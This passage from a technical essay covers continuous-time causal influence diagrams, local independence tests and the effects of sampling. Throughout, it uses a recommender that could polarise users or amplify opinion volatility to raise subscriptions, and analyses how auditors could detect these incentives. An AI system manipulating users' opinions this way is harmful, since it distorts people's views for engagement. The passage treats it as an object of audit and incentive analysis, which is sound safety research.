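Many other optimal policies fail the condition. The *value function* V gives the best attainable payoff from each state and time. If x' = a and the action a carries no penalty, it contributes a · ∂V/∂x to the payoff. The best action is the highest permitted one where V slopes upwards and the lowest where V slopes downwards. Engineers call such a policy *bang-bang*. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) derives the same pattern for problems common in reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the state. In *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026), the optimal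 control also takes only its minimum and maximum values, and can switch only where the slope of the value function jumps.

A policy that jumps can't be Lipschitz. Two states on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their actions differ by at least some fixed amount, so no finite Lipschitz constant K is large enough.

The following example is a new calculation. Let x be a user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and let a recommender push it at any speed a between −1 and 1, so that x' = a. The payoff at the final time T is |x(T)|, perhaps because people with strong views of either kind keep their subscriptions. The optimal rule is to push the user further in the direction they already lean, a = sign(x), and the best payoff with time τ left is |x| + τ.

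From x = 0, the paths x(t) = t and x(t) = −t both obey this rule. The first is positive at every later moment, so the rule keeps pushing it up, and the second is negative, so it is pushed down. The user's opinion ends at +T or −T, and nothing in the model determines which. The action at exactly x = 0 doesn't determine this either, because each path spends only an instant there. If that action is to do nothing, there are more solutions, since the opinion can stay at 0 for any length of time before leaving in either direction.

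An intervention can make a user exactly neutral, even if it may seem unlikely that a user starts out that way. If the opinion starts at x = 0.3 and the system is left undisturbed, the only outcome is 0.3 + T. If an experimenter resets the opinion to 0 at noon, two outcomes are possible, which checking only the undisturbed system would miss.

The opposite goal, minimising |x(T)|, can leave no outcome at all. The recommender can push the opinion towards neutral by setting a = −sign(x). Suppose it has only the speeds 1 and −1. The opinion can't leave 0, because the rule would push it straight back, but it can't stay there either, because the rule prescribes a non-zero speed. Holding it at 0 would take infinitely many switches in a finite time, a possibility that *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* also raises. In this example, allowing a = 0 at neutral gives a solution.

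### What "every optimal policy" then covers

Control incentives and response incentives both depend on what is true of *every* optimal policy, but if only Lipschitz policies are allowed, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose x(0) is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the recommender uses a = kx, cut off at −1 and 1. Over a day, its expected payoff falls short of the maximum by about 1/(2k²), which is 0.005 for k = 10 and 0.00005 for k = 100. Steeper policies do better, but no Lipschitz policy reaches the maximum. Because this class has no optimal policy, any statement about every optimal policy in it is vacuously true. Every variable therefore has both incentives, including variables that the recommender can't affect.

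Admitting every policy with a single outcome avoids this, but it also admits some policies that behave very differently. For example, the recommender could read the opinion once in the morning and push in that direction all day, choosing right if the opinion is neutral. This policy is optimal and has exactly one outcome, but it ignores any change in the opinion after the reading. The opinion at noon therefore has no response incentive, although the policy sign(x) responds to it.

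A third option is to keep sign(x) and require a verdict to hold under every solution. From neutral, both solutions give a payoff of T, while an opinion that behaved as if a were 0 would give 0. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on the opinion under both solutions, but whether it moves the user to the right remains undetermined. This is the most cautious reading, but it does not help when the equations have no solution.

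### Noise restores a single distribution

Adding noise gives dx = sign(x) dt + s dW, which has exactly one solution for almost every path of the noise, even though the policy jumps at x = 0. The Lipschitz condition is therefore sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. *Stochastic Optimal Control for Jump Diffusion Models with Singular Drifts* (2026) relies on the same effect in a noisy system where the feedback jumps when the state changes sign.

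With s = 0.1 and a neutral start, the noise dominates for roughly the first s² = 0.01 days, or 14 minutes. After that, the drift pushes the opinion further from neutral in whichever direction it already leans. A day later, the opinion is equally likely to be near 1 or near −1, typically within about 0.1, and the expected payoff is 1.005.

As s shrinks to zero, the probabilities of +T and −T each approach 1/2, and solutions that stay at 0 for a while get no weight. *Zero noise limit for multidimensional SDEs driven by a pointy gradient* (2019) describes a general version of this result, in which solutions that leave the ambiguous point faster get more weight. For example, if the user's opinion moved right at speed 2 but left at speed 1, it would go right with probability 2/3, however weak the noise.

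The type of noise also affects the outcome. If the speeds are equal but the noise is twice as strong to the right of neutral as to the left, the opinion goes right with probability only 1/5, because the stronger noise pushes it back across 0 more often. This holds however weak the noise is overall, so a modeller who adds noise only to get an answer partly determines that answer by choosing the type of noise.

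The noise also has to act on x directly. If it enters only through another variable, as in x' = sign(x) + y with y varying continuously from 0, both solutions remain.

Even very weak noise can change whether a response incentive is present. Suppose the opinion starts at 0.3. Without noise, the policy that reads it once is optimal, so there is no response incentive on the opinion at noon. With any noise, every optimal policy must keep track of the opinion and push left if outside influences have moved the user to −0.3 by noon, so the response incentive is present. But for s = 0.1 and no outside influence, the chance that the opinion ever crosses 0 is about 10⁻²⁶, so tracking it is worth almost nothing. The yes-or-no definition misses this because it doesn't measure the incentive's size.

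### Agents that react to each other at once

A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision represents something the agent observes before acting. If two systems watch each other continuously, each needs an arrow from the other, and neither acts first. In discrete time, a model can let each system observe only what the other did at earlier steps, but continuous time has no previous step.

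In *Four Essays on Decision and Game Theory*, Kern (2014) illustrates the problem with two players who can cooperate or defect at every moment. For two competing feeds, cooperating might mean holding back sensational posts. Each player cooperates as long as both have always cooperated, and otherwise defects forever. Permanent cooperation fits these strategies, but so does cooperation up to and including some time τ, followed by permanent defection. There is no first moment of defection, so every moment of defection follows an earlier one, as the strategies require. If each feed earns 2 a day while both cooperate and 1 while both defect, its payoff over T days could be anything from T to 2T.

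Kern's second pair of strategies has no outcome. The players start by cooperating and afterwards defect if and only if nobody has defected before. They can't cooperate forever, because the strategies then prescribe defection. But nobody can defect at a later time t either, because that requires that nobody defected before t, in which case the strategies already prescribed defection between the start and t.

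A single agent's strategy can also fail to determine a single outcome. In Stinchcombe's *Continuous Time Game Theory* (2013), a player starts at 0 and always plays the highest level played so far. Staying at 0 forever is consistent with this strategy, but so is moving to any higher level after any time. The strategy depends only on play before the current moment, so restricting policies to the strict past does not guarantee a single outcome. The restriction doesn't help with sign(x) either, because a continuous opinion's current value equals its limit from the past.

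Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine". They admit strategies whose outcomes converge to the same limit for any sequence of increasingly fine grids, and define this limit as the outcome. Kern's first pair of strategies gives permanent cooperation on every grid, and therefore in the limit. The second pair gives one defection at the first step after the start and cooperation from then on. In the limit, the players defect and return to cooperation at the same instant, which an ordinary path can't represent. Simon and Stinchcombe therefore use an enlarged set of histories that can include infinitely fast reactions.

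Some strategies do not lead to a limiting outcome as the time steps shrink. In Stinchcombe's example, one player tries to copy the other, who tries to do the opposite of the first. If each responds to the other's action one step earlier on a time grid, their actions repeat every four steps, so the cycle gets faster as the steps shrink.

These cases reflect a general property of continuous time. *Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) argues that players can evaluate their strategies only if every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome. Continuous-time games fail this requirement even though their rules specify who can do what at each moment. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) proves that, for a large class of games, the requirement holds if and only if the time axis is essentially well-ordered, which means roughly that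 every set of times has a first element. Ordinary time is not well-ordered, since there is no first instant after noon. A continuous-time causal game therefore needs some restriction on its policies or its rules.

### How repairs change the verdict

The most natural fix is to add a reaction delay δ to the policy, for example a = sign(x(t − δ)). One can then solve the equations one interval of length δ at a time, because the information the policy uses in each interval is already fixed. Such delays are often realistic. In *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Kalinin (2026) argues that in physical systems where influence takes time to travel, instantaneous loops are an artefact of leaving time out of the description.

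But a delay can hide an arbitrary choice. If the user has been exactly neutral until now, the delayed recommender moves them right, left or not at all, depending on the action its rule assigns at x = 0. Simulating the original rule in small time steps gives a result that depends on the same choice, and making the steps smaller won't reveal this dependence.

In the game, a delay changes the incentives themselves, so it must be a fact about the system. Suppose a feed earns 3 a day by defecting while its rival cooperates, and the rival uses Kern's first strategy with delay δ. The feed does best to cooperate until the last δ days and then defect, for a gain of δ. Its earlier actions can affect the rival's conduct, but its actions in the last δ days can't. If δ is as long as the whole game, the feed has no control incentive on the rival's conduct.

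In *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, Kamada and Rao (2023) let agents respond arbitrarily quickly, without a fixed delay. To make this possible, they require each strategy to produce only finitely many moves in any finite period, and to have a consistent course of play whenever the other players stop moving. Their approach suits a feed that changes its ranking from time to time but excludes one that adjusts it continuously.

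Kern objects to ruling out strategies for technical reasons, because one of them may be a deviation that would benefit a player. The same objection applies to incentives, since an "optimal" policy may only be the best of those that remain. In joint work with Alós-Ferrer, Kern instead builds reaction times into the rules of the game. In a causal game, this would mean drawing arrows into a decision only from actions that the agent has had time to observe.

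In the opinion example, an auditor checking whether the recommender polarises neutral users would reach opposite conclusions by smoothing the policy and by adding noise. Under the smoothed policy a = kx, cut off at −1 and 1, a neutral user stays neutral forever, however large k is. With even very weak noise, nearly every neutral user ends up with a strong opinion.

Penalizing effort also fails to make the policy continuous. With a penalty of a² per unit of time, the best speed falls from 1 to 1/2, but the policy still jumps from −1/2 to 1/2 at neutral, because moving left and moving right are still equally good there. For a real recommender, the choice between these repairs is partly empirical. If opinions fluctuate on their own, a noisy model describes them better, and the auditor should estimate the noise from data, including any difference in noise between the two sides of neutral.

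## Local independence as a test for influence

Once the equations give exactly one distribution of outcomes, the modeller can ask which processes influence which. The summary graph is of little help for a recommender that reacts to its users, because every process in the loop can reach every other. *Local independence* is a narrower notion, under which process B is locally independent of process A if A's past adds nothing to the prediction of B's immediate change, given the other recorded pasts. This can hold in only one direction, even between two processes in a loop.

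Tore Schweder introduced local independence in 1970 for Markov processes made up of several components. In 1987 Odd Aalen extended it to a much broader class of processes, though only for two at a time. *Graphical Models for Marked Point Processes based on Local Independence* (Didelez, 2007) describes an early application by Aalen and colleagues to menopause and a skin disease. Women developed the disease at a higher rate after menopause than before, but developing the disease did not change the rate at which they reached menopause. So menopause is locally independent of the disease, but not the reverse. Didelez extended the definition to any number of processes and represented the results as graphs.

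### Events and their rates

For events such as clicks, the *intensity* describes the immediate change. It is the expected number of events per unit of time, given the record so far. If N(t) counts the events up to time t and F(t−) is the record just before t, the intensity λ satisfies

λ(t) dt = E[dN(t) | F(t−)].

The intensity depends on which processes the record covers. B is locally independent of A given C if adding A's past to the pasts of B and C does not change B's intensity. Didelez assumes that no two processes have an event at the same instant, so that any dependence comes from the past and not from a shared shock.

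This example is a new calculation. A platform pins a post to the top of a user's feed at a random time, at a rate of 1 per hour, and leaves it there. The user clicks at a rate of 2 per hour before the post goes up and 3 per hour afterwards. Someone who sees both records computes a click intensity of 2 or 3. Someone who sees only the clicks computes 2 + p, where p is the probability that the post is already up. Suppose there are no clicks in the first t hours. The probability of no clicks and no post in that time is e^(−3t), and the probability of no clicks with the post going up at some point is t·e^(−3t), so p = t/(1 + t). After one hour without clicks, p is 0.5 and the intensity is 2.5. A click at that moment raises p to 0.6 and the intensity to 2.6. Seeing the record of the post changes the predicted click rate, so clicks are locally dependent on the post.

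In the other direction, the post goes up at a rate of 1 per hour until it is there, whatever the user has clicked, so it is locally independent of the clicks. The clicks are still evidence about whether the post has already gone up, since an hour without clicks lowers that probability from 63% to 50%. The two are therefore dependent in the ordinary sense. Ordinary independence is symmetric, so it can't express the difference between the two directions.

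The definition has to refer to the rate of B's clicks, because the shorter condition "B's present is independent of A's past, given B's past" would hold for every A in continuous time. Christgau, Petersen and Hansen (2022) explain why in *Nonparametric Conditional Local Independence Testing*. At any fixed moment, the number of clicks so far equals the number just before that moment, with probability one, so B's past already determines B's present.

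### From intensity to drift

In a stochastic differential equation, the drift takes the place of the intensity. Mogensen (2023), in *Faithful graphical representations of local independence*, covers both cases with one definition. Let λ_B be the intensity or the drift of B. Then B is locally independent of A given C if, at every time,

E[λ_B(t) | pasts of A and C] = E[λ_B(t) | past of C].

Here C may include B itself or leave it out, a choice that becomes important below.

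In the noisy recommender with scheduled content, the click rate has drift O − C. The records of opinion and clicks determine this drift, so the clicks are locally independent of the content. The opinion has drift A − O, and its noisy past reveals the content only roughly. The record of the content therefore improves the prediction of this drift, so the opinion is locally dependent on the content.

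### Reading a local independence graph

A local independence graph has one node per process. It has no arrow from A to B exactly when B is locally independent of A given the pasts of all processes except A, including B's own past. The graph can have loops, and two processes can have arrows in both directions between them.

Didelez introduced *δ-separation* to determine which local independences hold when the record covers fewer processes. It follows the blocking rules of d-separation but considers only trails whose last arrow points into the target. Arrows that leave the target represent its later effects on other processes, which have no bearing on what is about to happen to it.

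*Asymmetric Separation for Local Independence Graphs* (Didelez, 2012) analyzes a three-node loop with the same shape as the recommender, A → O → C → A, where A is the content, O the opinion and C the clicks. We assume that each process has its own noise and that the ranking follows the clicks gradually. To test whether the opinion directly influences the content, we take the content as the target. Only trails that end with an arrow into the target count, so the trail through A → O is ignored, and recording the clicks blocks O → C → A. The content is therefore locally independent of the opinion, given the clicks. When the opinion is the target, A → O counts and nothing blocks it. Every pair of processes in this loop is adjacent, so neither d-separation nor σ-separation yields any independence between the processes' whole paths.

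Recording more processes can also create dependence. Didelez imagines nurses who visit elderly patients at times unrelated to their health. The visits affect how often patients go to hospital, and underlying health affects both hospital stays and survival. If nobody measures health, including hospital stays in the record opens the trail visits → stays ← health → death. A patient who went to hospital despite a recent visit was probably very ill, while one who had no visit may have had a minor problem that a nurse could have treated. Given the record of hospital stays, the visits then help to predict death, although they have no direct effect on it. An auditor who asks whether posts make users cancel their subscriptions other than through clicks could likewise infer a direct effect that doesn't exist if an unrecorded mood affects both clicks and cancellations.

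### Hidden processes and equivalent graphs

Mogensen and Hansen (2018), in *Markov Equivalence of Marginalized Local Independence Graphs*, show how to remove hidden processes from a graph without losing track of their effects. A hidden common cause leaves a two-headed arrow between the processes it affects, and a hidden step in a causal chain leaves a direct arrow. The matching rule is *μ-separation*. B is μ-separated from A given C unless some route from A to B, possibly visiting a node more than once, meets all of these conditions:

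- A is not in C, and the last edge has an arrowhead at B;
- every collider on the route is in C or is an ancestor of something in C;
- no other intermediate node is in C.

The rule doesn't assume that C contains B's own past. Arrows from a process to itself therefore matter, whereas δ-separation takes them for granted.

If every process is visible and there are no exact cancellations, the local independences determine the whole graph. Ordinary independence is less informative because the graphs A → B and B → A imply the same ordinary independences. If some processes are hidden, several graphs can be equivalent, meaning that they encode the same local independences. Mogensen and Hansen prove that each class of equivalent graphs has a largest member, which contains every edge found in any of the others and can be constructed from the independences alone. They draw an edge of this graph as solid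 if every graph in the class has it and dashed if only some do. An auditor can see from the drawing which claims about influence the tests could settle.

In *Weak equivalence of local independence graphs*, Mogensen (2023) proves that deciding whether two local independence graphs are equivalent is coNP-complete, even for sparse graphs, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. The paper proposes coarser kinds of equivalence, which are easier to compute but distinguish fewer graphs. One of its examples is a network of alarms in an industrial plant, where the operators can't observe one of the alarms or the outside disturbances that set off others.

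### When an arrow is causal

Didelez warns against reading these arrows as causes without further assumptions, because the intensity is a prediction given an observed past, while a causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed that past.

Suppose breaking news makes a platform publish posts at 3 per hour instead of 1 and makes users click at 3 per hour instead of 2, but posts have no effect on clicks. If the record so far gives a probability of 0.5 that the news has broken, the predicted click rate is 2.5 per hour. A new post raises that probability to 0.75 and the predicted rate to 2.75. Without a record of the news, clicks are therefore locally dependent on posts, even though publishing an extra post by hand wouldn't change the click rate. *Causal screening in dynamical systems* (Mogensen, 2019) gives an example with the same structure and explains that tests involving other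 processes can sometimes rule out the false link. For instance, if random server delays affect when posts appear but don't help to predict clicks, then posts probably don't affect clicks.

*Graphical Criteria for the Identification of Marginal Causal Effects* by Røysland, Ryalen and colleagues (2022) states the required assumption precisely. A model is *causally valid* for an intervention on A if the intervention replaces A's intensity but doesn't change how any other intensity depends on the past. The model with only posts and clicks fails this condition, but adding the news can fix that.

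Given causal validity, one can estimate the effect of an intervention by re-weighting observed cases. If the intervention multiplies A's intensity λ by ρ, each case gets the weight

W(t) = (product of ρ over A's events up to t) × exp(−∫₀ᵗ (ρ − 1) λ ds).

To find out what would happen if the platform pinned its post at a rate of 2 per hour instead of 1, we weight a user whose post went up after s hours by 2e^(−s). A user who got the post after six minutes counts 1.81 times, and one who got it after two hours counts 0.27 times. No weights can reproduce a plan to pin the post at exactly noon, because the original policy has zero probability of doing that. In *Counterfactual Analyses with Graphical Models Based on Local Independence*, Røysland (2012) notes that such weights have sometimes proved too unstable to use, and compares the short-term predictions with and without the intervention to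 derive conditions under which the method works.

Some hidden processes do no harm. Røysland and colleagues call them *eliminable* if one can remove them in groups, each of which is δ-separated, given the processes still in the model, either from the process that the intervention changes or from all the other processes of interest. In their medical example, a pharmacy shortage may delay treatment without affecting anything else, and a change of job may affect the disease but not the treatment. One can ignore both, provided the new treatment policy doesn't depend on them. The breaking news is not eliminable because it affects both posts and clicks. Users' departures from the platform need similar care because they cut off the data and may share causes with clicks.

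A missing arrow does not guarantee the absence of influence either. Røysland and colleagues construct a case with two kinds of event and a hidden trait that raises the rate of both from 1 to 2. The first event directly lowers the rate of the second, but observing it also makes the trait more likely, which raises the predicted rate by the same amount. The second event is therefore locally independent of the first. With even odds on the trait, the second event's predicted rate after one unit of time is 1.12, whether or not the first event has happened. If someone prevents the first event, the predicted rate is 1.27, because the first event's absence is no longer evidence against the trait. Such cancellations violate *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph.

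### Immediate and later influence

Economists use a related idea called Granger causality, in which A Granger-causes B if A's past helps to predict B's future. In Boeken and Mooij's continuous-time version, A does not Granger-cause B if, for every time s, A's path up to s is independent of B's whole path after s, given the other paths up to s. Local independence concerns only the first instant of B's path after s.

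Suppose a platform shows either all favourable content or none, and keeps to its choice all day. At noon, the drift of the click rate is O − C in both cases, where O is opinion and C is the click rate, so clicks are locally independent of the content given opinion and clicks. But the content still Granger-causes clicks, because with the same opinion and click rate at noon, the expected click rate a day later is 0.26 higher with favourable content. This difference arises because the content changes the opinion in the meantime.

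Boeken and Mooij prove that, under their solvability conditions, the absence of Granger causality implies local independence. The converse holds when the target's own past is the only other record. They also show that, if there are no hidden common causes, A can Granger-cause B only if a directed path leads from A to B. Under faithfulness, A Granger-causes B whenever such a path exists. Granger causality thus corresponds to direct or indirect influence, and local dependence to direct influence only.

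For a large class of noisy systems, the causal graph is itself a local independence graph, so if A doesn't appear in B's equation, B is locally independent of A given all the other processes. But in two simple cases, B is locally independent of A even though A appears in B's equation.

### Failure 1: a world without noise

Without noise, the opinion follows dO/dt = A − O. If the opinion is 0.4 and all content is favourable (A = 1), the opinion rises at 0.6 per day. That slope can already be read from the opinion's recent past, so the record of the content adds nothing to the prediction. As Boeken and Mooij point out, the same is true of any differentiable process whose own past is in the record. The noise-free recommender therefore has no local dependence anywhere, although its content still moves opinions.

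The opinion is locally independent of the content only when the opinion has no noise. Any amount of noise makes it locally dependent, even if the content's record then adds very little information. With noise of strength s, one can estimate a constant level of content from a day's record of the opinion, with a typical error of s. The content's record is therefore still useful at s = 0.1 but almost redundant at s = 0.001.

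One way to fix the test is to leave the opinion's own past out of the record, which Mogensen and Hansen's definition allows. Suppose the opinion starts at 0.4 and the content is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The predicted initial drift is 0.1 without the record of the content and −0.4 or 0.6 with it, so the test detects the influence again.

This repair can create false influence in the other direction. Suppose the content is known to be 1, and the opinion starts at 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. The opinion's predicted initial drift is then 0.6. Since O = C + dC/dt, the opinion can be worked out from the click record almost at once, which changes the prediction to 0.8 or 0.4. The opinion therefore appears to depend on clicks, even though clicks have no effect on it. In μ-separation terms, the route goes from C back to O and then along O's arrow to itself.

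Leaving out the target's past is therefore suitable for detecting a connection, but not for finding its direction. When the modeller has the equations, it is better to use the causal graph itself, which has an arrow from A to O because A appears in O's equation. An intervention on A would confirm the arrow. This approach requires causal knowledge or an experiment, since prediction alone isn't enough to establish the arrow.

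### Failure 2: influence through the noise

Content can also make an opinion more volatile without pushing it either way. Let O be an opinion with 0 as neutral, and suppose

dO = −O dt + (1 + A) dW.

The drift is −O whatever the content is, so the opinion is locally independent of the content. But raising A from 0 to 1 doubles the size of the noise. In the long run, the standard deviation of the opinion rises from 0.71 to 1.41, and the share of users more than 1 away from neutral rises from 16% to 48%. If strong views of either kind keep people subscribed, so that the payoff is the average distance from neutral, a recommender could double its payoff from 0.56 to 1.13 through an influence that doesn't change the drift.

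The causal graph includes this arrow too, because Boeken and Mooij draw one whenever a process affects the drift or the size of the noise. One can detect the arrow from data by comparing whole stretches of path. In *Causal Discovery in Stochastic Processes with Signature Kernel Conditional Independence Tests*, Manten, Casolo and colleagues (2024) criticise local independence for capturing only dependence through the drift, and test whether the paths of processes over chosen intervals are independent. The opinion's path is rougher when A is high, so the two paths are dependent. Splitting the paths into past and future then helps to determine the direction of the arrow.

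The target's own past can be a problem here too. The squared changes of the opinion over an hour add up to about 0.042 if A is 0 and 0.167 if A is 1. With measurements every second, this sum is typically within about 2.4% of its expected value, so the opinion's past reveals the content almost exactly. With a perfectly continuous record, it reveals the content exactly, and the record of the content adds nothing to any test that conditions on that past. Comparing stretches of path therefore fixes the problem only if the opinion's past is left out or recorded coarsely. For the same reason, it doesn't fix the noise-free case while the target's past remains in the record.

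### Testing with data

Christgau and colleagues developed a test for targets that consist of events. One of their examples is whether pension savings affect the risk of death, given a person's health or employment history. The test has three steps when applied to the pinned post.

1. Predict the click rate from the record without the post, and let M be the running difference between actual and expected clicks.
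2. Predict from the same record whether the post is up, and let G be the error of that prediction.
3. Add up the products of the two errors over time and average over users, which gives γ(t) = E[∫₀ᵗ G dM].

If clicks are locally independent of the post, γ stays at zero. When the post has a 0.5 probability of being up, given the click record, G is 0.5 or −0.5. The true click rate minus the predicted rate then has the same value as G, so γ grows by 0.25 per hour.

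The two predictions can come from flexible machine learning methods, because their errors enter the result mainly as a product. With n users, that product has to shrink faster than 1/√n, which it does if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Christgau and colleagues prefer this to fitting a standard parametric model of event rates, since leaving one process out of such a model generally makes the model wrong for the remaining processes. But γ measures a covariance, so it can be zero even when there is an influence. For instance, if both very high and very low shares of favourable posts raised the click rate, the positive and negative products could cancel.

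*Conditional Local Independence Testing for Dynamic Causal Discovery* (Liu, Sun and Wang, 2025) extends the test to stochastic differential equations by replacing the intensity with the drift. It assumes that the noise has constant strength and affects every combination of variables. These assumptions exclude both failures, so the user has to check them before relying on a negative result. The paper works out the estimation for linear drift, using many independent copies of the system measured at regular intervals. The recommender's equations fit this setting if the content has its own constant noise and responds linearly to clicks.

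Manten and colleagues' test allows irregular measurements and noise that depends on other processes, but their method for recovering the graph assumes there are no loops except a process's dependence on itself. They prove that no set of such path tests can always recover the full graph when it has longer loops. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a feed that reacts to clicks, and so far no test covers both feedback and influence through the noise.

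The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of processes. Mogensen's 2019 screening method needs fewer tests because it only determines which observed processes affect which others, directly or through hidden steps. Its output can contain false arrows, but under a weaker form of faithfulness it doesn't omit a real one. False arrows are safer than omissions in an audit, because an auditor would treat the lack of a path from content to opinion as a reason to rule out influence, but would only investigate further if there were a path.

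## What sampling, feedback and equilibrium do to a causal graph

In continuous time, some policies have no single outcome and some influences can't be detected by prediction. A modeller has good reason to avoid these problems by cutting time into short steps and applying the discrete definitions unchanged. Sokol and Hansen proved that a stepwise model approaches the stochastic differential equation as the steps shrink, with or without interventions. Most measurements come at separate times anyway, and a feed runs on servers that compute one ranking per request. *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) works in discrete time partly because noisy systems are especially hard to handle in continuous time. It uses vector autoregressions, standard econometric models that predict each variable from recent values of all the variables.

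### Two ways to cut up time

Discretising the equations and discretising the data give different graphs. The following example, which is a new calculation, uses the chain A → O → C from content to opinion to clicks. The content now follows its own noisy process, dA = −A dt + s dW_A, and the equations for O and C are the same as before. All three variables now stand for deviations from their usual levels.

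Cutting up the equations means multiplying each drift by the step length Δ. Cutting up the data means letting the process run continuously and recording it every Δ days. The exact rule for the recorded click rate is then

C(t + Δ) = e^(−Δ) [C(t) + Δ·O(t) + (Δ²/2)·A(t)] + noise.

The table compares the weights that each method gives to the current values when predicting the next click rate.

| Step | Method | Weight of A | Weight of O | Weight of C |
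|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Stepwise equations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 day | Sampled process | 0.184 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.1 days | Stepwise equations | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 days | Sampled process | 0.0045 | 0.0905 | 0.905 |

The stepwise equations have the right arrows but give the wrong values. With a step of one day, they predict that tomorrow's click rate will equal today's opinion. Sampling the process daily corrects the values but adds a direct link from content to clicks, half as strong as the link from opinion to clicks. This link appears because content moves the opinion and the opinion moves clicks within the same day, and the opinion isn't measured in between.

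### Which conclusions survive sampling

Boeken and Mooij define a *subsampled* system, which keeps only the values at the measurement times. They solve the equations for the stretches between measurements and substitute the solutions into the remaining equations. The remaining variables keep their distributions, with or without interventions on their values at the measurement times. However, subsampling may remove independencies. In their gene circuit, two proteins are independent given the whole path of a third, but they may be dependent given only its sampled values. Local independence graphs have a similar problem.

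In the chain, knowing the opinion's whole path blocks the route from content to clicks, but knowing only a few points on that path doesn't. If we know the click rate at the start of a day and the opinion only at the start and end, the initial content still has a weight of 0.058 in predicting the click rate at the end of the day.

The extra arrow correctly describes a different intervention. If an experimenter raises the content by one unit at midnight, leaves the opinion and click rate as they are at that moment, and then lets everything run, the next day's click rate is 0.184 higher. The opinion carries this effect between measurements, so "direct" here does not mean "not by way of opinion".

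Sampling also changes what it means to hold a variable fixed. If a platform keeps content one unit above its usual level, the opinion eventually rises by one unit too. In a model sampled daily, the same intervention resets the content once a day and lets it drift back in between, so the measured opinion rises by only 0.58 units. With ten samples a day, it rises by 0.95.

Short steps make these errors small. The extra link is Δ/2 times as strong as the real one, so it shrinks faster as the step gets shorter. With daily measurements of one user, a regression would typically detect the real link from opinion to clicks at two standard errors after about 33 days, and the extra link after about 150 days. With ten measurements a day, the real link would take about 10 days and the extra one nearly 12 years. Discretising works well for estimating effects if the modeller knows how fast the system moves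 and can measure it much faster than that.

Shortening the step works less well for yes-or-no criteria. However short the step, the weight of A isn't zero, so the sampled graph has the arrow, which disappears only in the limit. A criterion based on whether O blocks the route from A to C therefore gives the same wrong answer at every step length. It fails the third test for a translated definition, which requires the answer to converge to the right one.

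Directed paths are more robust to sampling. In the chain, no directed path leads from clicks to content, and the weight of C in predicting A is exactly zero at every step length. In general, sampling can merge several arrows into one, but it can't create a directed path between processes that had none. Of the four incentives, this favours the control incentive, because its criterion is a directed path from the decision through a variable to the utility. The value of information depends directly on blocking. Response incentives and the value of control depend on it indirectly, because their criteria first delete the arrows from useless observations, and an observation is useless if the others block its routes to the utility. When sampling opens a blocked route, these criteria delete fewer arrows. The resulting errors are false alarms, which an auditor may prefer to missed incentives.

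### Sampling can also hide or reverse an influence

A missing path in the sampled graph doesn't guarantee a missing path in the underlying one. Suppose that interest in a topic leads a feed to show more posts about it, and that the posts satiate the interest. Measured as deviations from their averages, interest I and posts P might follow

I' = −I/2 − 2πP

P' = 2πI − P/2

plus independent noise of equal strength in each. Interest and posts then chase each other in a cycle lasting one day. In a new calculation, the links depend on the measurement interval as follows:

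- every 6 hours, interest raises the next measurement of posts (weight 0.88) and posts lower the next measurement of interest (−0.88);
- every 18 hours, both signs are reversed, so interest seems to suppress posts and posts seem to raise interest (−0.69 and 0.69);
- every 24 hours, each variable depends only on its own last value (0.61).

The daily measurements have the same distribution as those of two unconnected variables. They would also fit a loop that turned twice a day, so no amount of daily data can distinguish these possibilities.

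*Neural graphical modelling in continuous-time* (2021) describes both problems in general. One discrete-time model may fit several continuous mechanisms, and one mechanism may yield very different discrete-time conclusions at different intervals. The paper cites a result by Kuiper and Ryan that consistent conclusions at all intervals can be expected only for stable, non-oscillating systems with two variables, and few recommenders would meet those conditions. The 24-hour case also limits the usefulness of directed paths. If the continuous equations contain no path, that absence still holds after sampling, but an auditor who finds no path in sampled data has to rule out a cycle that fits the sampling interval.

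### The path criterion inside a loop

Sampling leaves the criterion for control incentives largely intact, but feedback makes it nearly useless. Suppose the ranking uses a popularity score R computed from clicks, so that the summary graph is A → O → C → R → A, and the payoff U is the total number of clicks. The opinion meets the criterion through A → O → C → U. The popularity score also meets it, through A → O → C → R → A → O → C → U, and so does anything else the modeller puts in the loop, including every observation the policy reacts to.

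One could exclude the score by disallowing paths that return through the decision A, but this would sometimes be wrong. If the score is the policy's only memory, content shown in the morning can leave a trace in it that improves the choice of content in the afternoon. The policy then has a reason to influence its own later observations.

A time-split graph handles this better because it separates morning content from afternoon content. The path from morning content through the score to afternoon content is then an ordinary path through a later decision. The graph also rules out a control incentive for afternoon content on the morning's opinion. If the platform counts only morning clicks, no content has a control incentive on the afternoon's opinion either.

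These distinctions all come from the order of events. If the modeller divides the day into hours, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to pair an hour of content with an hour of opinion. The graph rules out the 276 pairs in which the opinion comes first. It allows the 276 in which the content comes first and the 24 in which both fall in the same hour, as long as some of the counted clicks come late enough. The same count applies to the popularity score. Shorter intervals reduce the proportion of pairs that fall in the same interval, but they never separate the opinion from the score.

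Delays in the system can separate them. If engineers recompute the score only at midnight, Tuesday's clicks affect Wednesday's content but not Tuesday's, so there is no loop within a day. If the payoff is Tuesday's clicks, Tuesday's content can have a control incentive on Tuesday's opinion but not on the score computed that night. The midnight boundary comes from how the platform works, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary time step. An auditor may learn more from the platform's update schedule than from a finer time grid.

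Splitting time also makes some new questions answerable. A summary graph has one node per process, so it can't represent a process's effect on its own future. Boeken and Mooij show how to estimate one such effect in their gene circuit, that of a protein's level during the first part of a period on its level at the end. They use only passive observations and adjust for the protein that suppresses it. The method works provided that the paths in question can occur naturally.

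### Variables that leave time unspecified

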